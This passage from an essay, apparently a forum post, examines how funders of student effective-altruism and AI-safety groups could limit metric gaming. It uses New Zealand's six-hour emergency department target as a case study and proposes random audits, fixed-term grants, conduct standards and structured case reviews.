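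Using several measures helps only if organizers can't inflate them all in the same way. Manheim gives the example of a school that responds to cheating on tests by adding tests in more subjects. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) set its pilot groups four goals, but three of them (engaged members, course completions and conference attendance) will probably rise if a group recruits more people. None of the four covers how organizers treat students. Elsewhere in the plan, CEA wanted at least two of the ten groups to become models of good reasoning as well as of community building, but it gave no measure for this.

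In 2018, CEA tried a version of choosing measures afterwards when it let grantees submit outcomes that its main career count left out. It decided against judging everything case by case because that would leave grantees more uncertain and make the programme harder for other funders to evaluate. Manheim suggests a compromise in which the funder publishes a list of measures at the start and an outsider later drops some or changes their weights. Organizers then have less reason to inflate a measure, because the outsider may notice the inflation and drop the measure.

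Manheim also recommends setting a standard to reach instead of rewarding every increase. If the standard is eight engaged members, a group that already has nine gains nothing by stretching the definition of "engaged" to report twelve. Groups just short of eight still have a reason to stretch it.

### What New Zealand's hospitals did

Nobody seems to have tested these strategies on student groups, but researchers have studied how hospitals responded to a target that nobody independently checked. In July 2009 the New Zealand government told public hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. It published results every three months and imposed no formal penalties, but chief executives with poor results could expect a phone call.

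*Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals that handled over a quarter of the country's emergency visits, using visit records from 2007 to 2012 and 68 interviews with clinicians and managers. The interviewer had not asked about gaming, but people at all four hospitals brought it up.

They described "clock-stopping", which meant recording patients as having left while they were still in the department, perhaps waiting for an ambulance. Staff also moved patients who were close to six hours into short-stay units, where the clock no longer ran. These units have legitimate medical uses, but staff sometimes used them just to meet the target.

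The records support these accounts. About 10% of visits recorded as lasting 360 to 369 minutes should have lasted exactly 360, the last minute that met the target. *Games People Play* (Lines, 2020) gives the actual shares as 11% to 38% after the target began. By 2012, unusually many admitted patients were also leaving in the last 15 minutes before the deadline. This is weaker evidence, because it would also happen if staff really did hurry patients along.

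At the fourth hospital, 24% of patients in 2012 had recorded stays of under 15 minutes. Many had been referred by their family doctors and went straight to the short-stay unit, but the hospital counted them as emergency visits that met the target. Leaving out all the very short stays would lower the score it reported late that year only slightly, from 97.8% to about 97%.

The short-stay units probably made more difference. In *New Zealand’s emergency department target*, Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues (2017) calculated the median stay across the same four hospitals with and without time in these units:

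| Median stay in hours | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As hospitals reported it | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Including short-stay units | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Patients moved through faster in the first 18 months or so. After that, the reported figure kept improving but the full stay did not.

The 2019 study traced the gaming mainly to senior managers. At the first hospital, a chief executive put heavy pressure on emergency staff who had few spare beds. At the fourth, managers planned around a new short-stay unit. At the third, managers pushed less and some clinicians objected to fudging the times. That hospital had relatively little gaming and the worst official result, at 84.8%. The study also found more gaming as hospitals got closer to the target, which suggests that a student group with seven engaged members needs more careful checking than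 one with two.

### Real gains, and the argument over checking

The target also seems to have helped patients. In *Impact of a national time target for ED length of stay*, Jones, Wells and colleagues (2017) analysed 5.8 million emergency visits in 18 of New Zealand's 20 health districts, comparing 2012 with a projection from pre-target trends. Stays were 1.1 hours shorter than projected, even when time in short-stay units was included, and deaths in emergency departments were 58% lower. The share of patients readmitted within 30 days was about one percentage point higher. The study's funder, the Health Research Council of New Zealand, issued a press release, *Fewer deaths in EDs when length of stay reduced*, that linked the target with hundreds fewer deaths.

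These estimates depend on projections of what would have happened without the target. The actual median stay hardly changed, from 3.18 hours in 2008 to 3.17 in 2012, so the gain of 1.1 hours assumes that stays would otherwise have kept getting longer. Deaths among patients admitted for planned treatment, whom the target did not cover, were also 42% below the projection, so hospitals may have been improving for other reasons. Still, the share of emergency patients who died in the department fell by almost half, from 0.130% to 0.068%.

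Tenbensel and colleagues argued that gaming was inevitable because nobody independently checked the hospitals' figures. But none of the four hospitals had independent checks, so the study could not test whether checks would have prevented gaming. In England, audits of a similar target produced very different figures from the hospitals' own, which suggests that audits can at least detect gaming.

Hamblin and Shuker (2020), of New Zealand's Health Quality and Safety Commission, replied in *Beyond Targets* that targets tend to bring real progress first, which gaming then exaggerates. They thought checks had a place but cost money. They also described a spiral in which officials who distrust reported figures demand more reporting, and staff then trust the officials less. They wanted central government and local services to agree on aims and measures together, so that staff would have less reason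 to game the measures, but admitted that a similar approach in Britain had not solved everything.

New Zealand stopped publishing the results after a change of government in 2017, but has since brought the target back. According to DPMC's *Shorter stays in emergency departments* (2026), a government factsheet, hospitals met the six-hour limit for 68.0% of patients in September 2023 and 74.4% in the March 2026 quarter. The 18 districts in the earlier study had met it for 92.3% in 2012. Demand has also grown, so the fall doesn't prove that publishing results had kept performance up. But a funder that drops a target shouldn't assume the gains will last.

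### How far this applies to volunteers

New Zealand hospitals gamed this target even though there were no bonuses or fines. CEA hasn't announced any penalty for pilot groups that miss its goals, but the hospitals' experience suggests that publicity and a phone call expressing disappointment may be enough to cause gaming. Good intentions may not prevent it. One hospital worker, who thought the practice unsafe, said that nurses recorded patients as gone while they were still in the department.

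The comparison is weaker in other ways. Volunteers can quit if they dislike a target, and a student group has no layer of managers like those who drove the gaming in the hospitals. The closest equivalent may be a mentor at CEA or Kairos who wants the groups they advise to do well. Volunteers also have less time for checks. Manheim cites research finding that autonomy worked better than close monitoring for civil servants, and argues that measurement can discourage people who are mainly self-motivated, as most student organizers probably are.

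A funder also has far less data on student groups than a hospital has on its patients. A hospital records tens of thousands of visits a year, enough to reveal a suspicious number of stays of exactly 360 minutes. If four of CEA's ten pilot groups reported exactly eight engaged members and none reported seven, that could easily be chance, so the funder would have to look at individual cases.

### Keeping the count away from the grant

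One option is to separate the figures a group uses to learn from the figures a funder uses to allocate money. Manheim suggests using performance data to find people who are doing well and have them mentor those who are struggling. An organizer who reports that only 3 of 20 students came back after the first session should get advice rather than a smaller grant.

Figures collected to help groups may end up being used to judge them, even if nobody intends that. Manheim describes a British reading test that was meant to identify young children who needed help, but schools and officials soon used it to judge teachers. A funder could guard against this by letting mentors see each group's figures while the people who decide on grants see only totals for all groups. Mentors would still have to report serious misconduct. The drawback is that a weak group might keep its funding for longer.

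Student groups have tried parts of this. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by the founders of the University of British Columbia's group, advises others to set measurable goals and track them, because the founders found their own goals too vague. *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%*, a quarterly update from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), describes how CEA and group leaders counted the people their programmes had helped become highly engaged over two school years. But no funder of student groups seems to have published a rule against using such figures in grant decisions.

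Fixed terms also help, because organizers can't lose their funding over a bad semester until the term ends. CEA offered two-year jobs in 2021 because of insecurity, and its quarterly update shows another reason for fixed terms. CEA had raised its bar so much that some grants it had made earlier that summer might no longer have met it. An organizer who had to reapply could have lost funding even if the group had done just as well as before. Kairos, whose own funding covers two years, could pass some of that security on to the groups it supports.

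### Outside checks and written cases

A funder doesn't need to audit every group every year. If it picks two out of ten at random each year, each group has a one-in-five chance of being audited in any given year and a roughly even chance of being audited at least once over three years. Organizers who know this have less reason to stretch definitions.

Checking every group would be expensive. Longterm Wiki's *16 days of research consulting services to help AI Safety Support* records a $5,900 grant for outside help evaluating an AI safety organization, or about $370 a day. Two days at that rate would cost about half of CEA's largest default grant for a group's yearly expenses.

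Sharing an evaluator might make reviews less expensive. *Improving Impact Infrastructure in the Talent Space* draws on interviews with seven funders of organizations that help people do more good through their careers. It proposes standard indicators and recommends exploring an independent evaluation agency. Most of the funders did not treat past impact data as their main criterion, so few might use an agency's findings, although the interviews also suggested that better reporting could attract more money.

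A written case review can cover what a count leaves out. The reviewer picks a few students at random, including at least one who left, talks to them and writes a page or two on what the group changed for each. The organizers can then correct mistakes. Random selection matters because organizers would naturally pick the successes. CEA collected short "impact stories" from its accelerator groups in 2022, such as one about two course graduates and an organizer starting an AI safety hub. These stories show what a group can achieve but don't cover the students for whom nothing happened.

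Reviews that groups write themselves have a similar problem. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported placing more than 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26, which its organizers called an outlier year. They advised other groups to identify potential talent during the introductory course and devote a lot of experienced organizers' time to great people. This strategy may have helped, but the organizers also thought they had attracted better members that year. Interviewing students they had not singled out would show whether the strategy also had drawbacks, as it did in Dave's class at Columbia.

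### Standards that a high count can't offset

If a funder gives each group a single overall score, 12 engaged members could outweigh a complaint that an organizer pressured someone into applying for a job. A minimum standard prevents that. The funder might require organizers to get permission before keeping notes on a student, to tell students when a conversation is part of recruitment, and to let people disagree or leave without pestering them. A group that broke these rules would have to fix the problem before its next grant, however many members it had.

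This approach has some history with student groups, but CEA's 2018 condition that grantees represent the community well was too vague to check. When Bergal and Zabel announced Open Philanthropy's fellowship, they wanted to make funding easy for strong organizers while limiting the harm that unsuitable ones could do. *Bad omens in current community building* criticizes behaviour that would be a good starting point for more specific rules.

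Someone outside the group should handle complaints, since a student is unlikely to report an organizer to that organizer's friends. The funder should also present the rules as a minimum. When regulators limited flight crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule them as close to the limit as possible. Organizers could likewise follow every rule while pressuring students in ways the rules don't mention.

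Some safeguards don't require judging a group's results. For example, Kairos gives groups without their own legal entity a card with a spending cap instead of paying money into an organizer's bank account. This limits how much of the grant an organizer can misspend.

### One review, step by step

Suppose the hypothetical group reports 8 highly engaged members one year and 12 the next, after its organizers moved hours from discussions to personal follow-up. Its funder orders a review.

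Two reviewers who don't know the group draw 6 of the 12 students at random. They judge every student by the definition from CEA's 2022 census (100 hours, a listed action and recent contact). The organizers supply a short file on each student, with the student's permission. Four of the six meet the definition. Of the other two, one had spent only about 30 hours and one had talked about applying for internships but hadn't applied.

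The best estimate is that 8 of the 12 qualify. The true figure could be anywhere from 4 (if none of the other six do) to 10 (if all of them do). Nobody has checked the previous year's 8, so the rise from 8 to 12 may still reflect a real increase. If a third of those 8 also failed, the real number would have risen from about 5 to 8. The funder should ask the reviewers to check the other six files and all eight from the previous year, without telling them which year each came from. They should also look at a few of the 48 students whom the organizers did not count, in case some qualify.

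If all six files had passed, the funder could have been fairly confident in the count. If four of the 12 didn't qualify, six files picked at random would all pass only 3% of the time.

Two years after the course, the reviewers survey all 60 students who started it. Forty-five answer, and 4 of them are still involved. Depending on how many of the other 15 are still involved, the total is between 4 and 19. If they resembled the people who answered, it would be about 5, but people who have left are probably less likely to reply.

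This range is too wide to compare with the 4 who stayed from the previous year's course. The funder can learn more by asking how many of the 12 reported members answered. If 11 did and 3 of them are still involved, then only 3 or 4 of the 12 have stayed, whatever happened to the other 48 students. The funder can then conclude that the count of 12 greatly overstated how many people would stay, but not that the organizers lied, that the extra follow-up was useless or that the group did no good, because some of those who left may be doing valuable work elsewhere.

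Next, the reviewers should try to reach the 15 missing students personally. If 9 reply and one of them is still involved, the range narrows to between 5 and 11. They should also ask the members who left what they are doing now, whether the course influenced it and what they thought of the discussions. If several say the discussions became dull, the funder has a specific problem to raise with the organizers. Until the reviewers have these answers, the funder could reasonably renew the grant at the same level for a fixed term, rather than increase it because of the rise to 12.

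If two reviewers each spend half an hour per file, checking the first six files would take 6 hours. Following up 60 starters would take about 75 hours. At $370 for an eight-hour day, both would cost roughly $3,700. That is far too much to spend reviewing a group that spends $1,000 a year on pizza, but it may be worthwhile for one with paid organizers. A funder could check only files at the smaller groups and run the follow-up survey at a few groups chosen at random.

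### Judgement and connections

Funders who rely less on counts have to rely more on judgement, which may favour organizers they already know. An organizer who met someone the funder trusts at a retreat can get a reference from them, while a stranger at a little-known university may have only attendance figures to show. Manheim acknowledges that people who depend on others' opinions may win them over by "sucking up", and may turn on each other if one person's gain is another's loss.

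Relying on numbers doesn't always protect outsiders, however. An organizer in Berkeley commented on CEA's 2018 update that the programme had turned her down for lack of data. She reapplied in the fall, and CEA gave her $14,000 towards rent for a community space. A new organizer has no record yet, so a funder that insists on numbers will favour groups that somebody has already funded.

Someone also has to decide what to count. A commenter, Michael, objected that CEA's list of approved careers drew on 80,000 Hours' priorities and would leave out people who moved into global poverty or animal welfare work. CEA replied that it expected to accept any organization on 80,000 Hours' job board, which included both fields, and would consider other careers individually. An organizer whose members cared about other causes would still have had to persuade CEA's staff to count their careers.

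Connections can also matter before anyone looks at a group's results. The head of CEA's university groups team wrote in a comment that most of the talented people CEA wanted to reach were not at the famous universities in its pilot programme, but thought extra effort at those universities was still worthwhile. An excellent group at another university could not have joined the pilot by reporting a higher count.

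Funders should therefore keep using counts as one piece of evidence, especially when nobody at the funder knows the organizers. They can also ask every applicant the same questions, use reviewers with no ties to the group, and give written reasons that applicants can challenge. Kairos already has a common application for Pathfinder that should take no more than 90 minutes, although its recorded answers let reviewers recognize people they know. Small starter grants for anyone who meets the conduct standard would give newcomers a chance to build a record.

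The funder can also check its own decisions for favouritism. Before reading each application, reviewers could note whether they know the applicant. After a few rounds, the funder could compare applicants with similar plans and results. If the ones its reviewers knew were much more likely to get money, it should bring in different reviewers.
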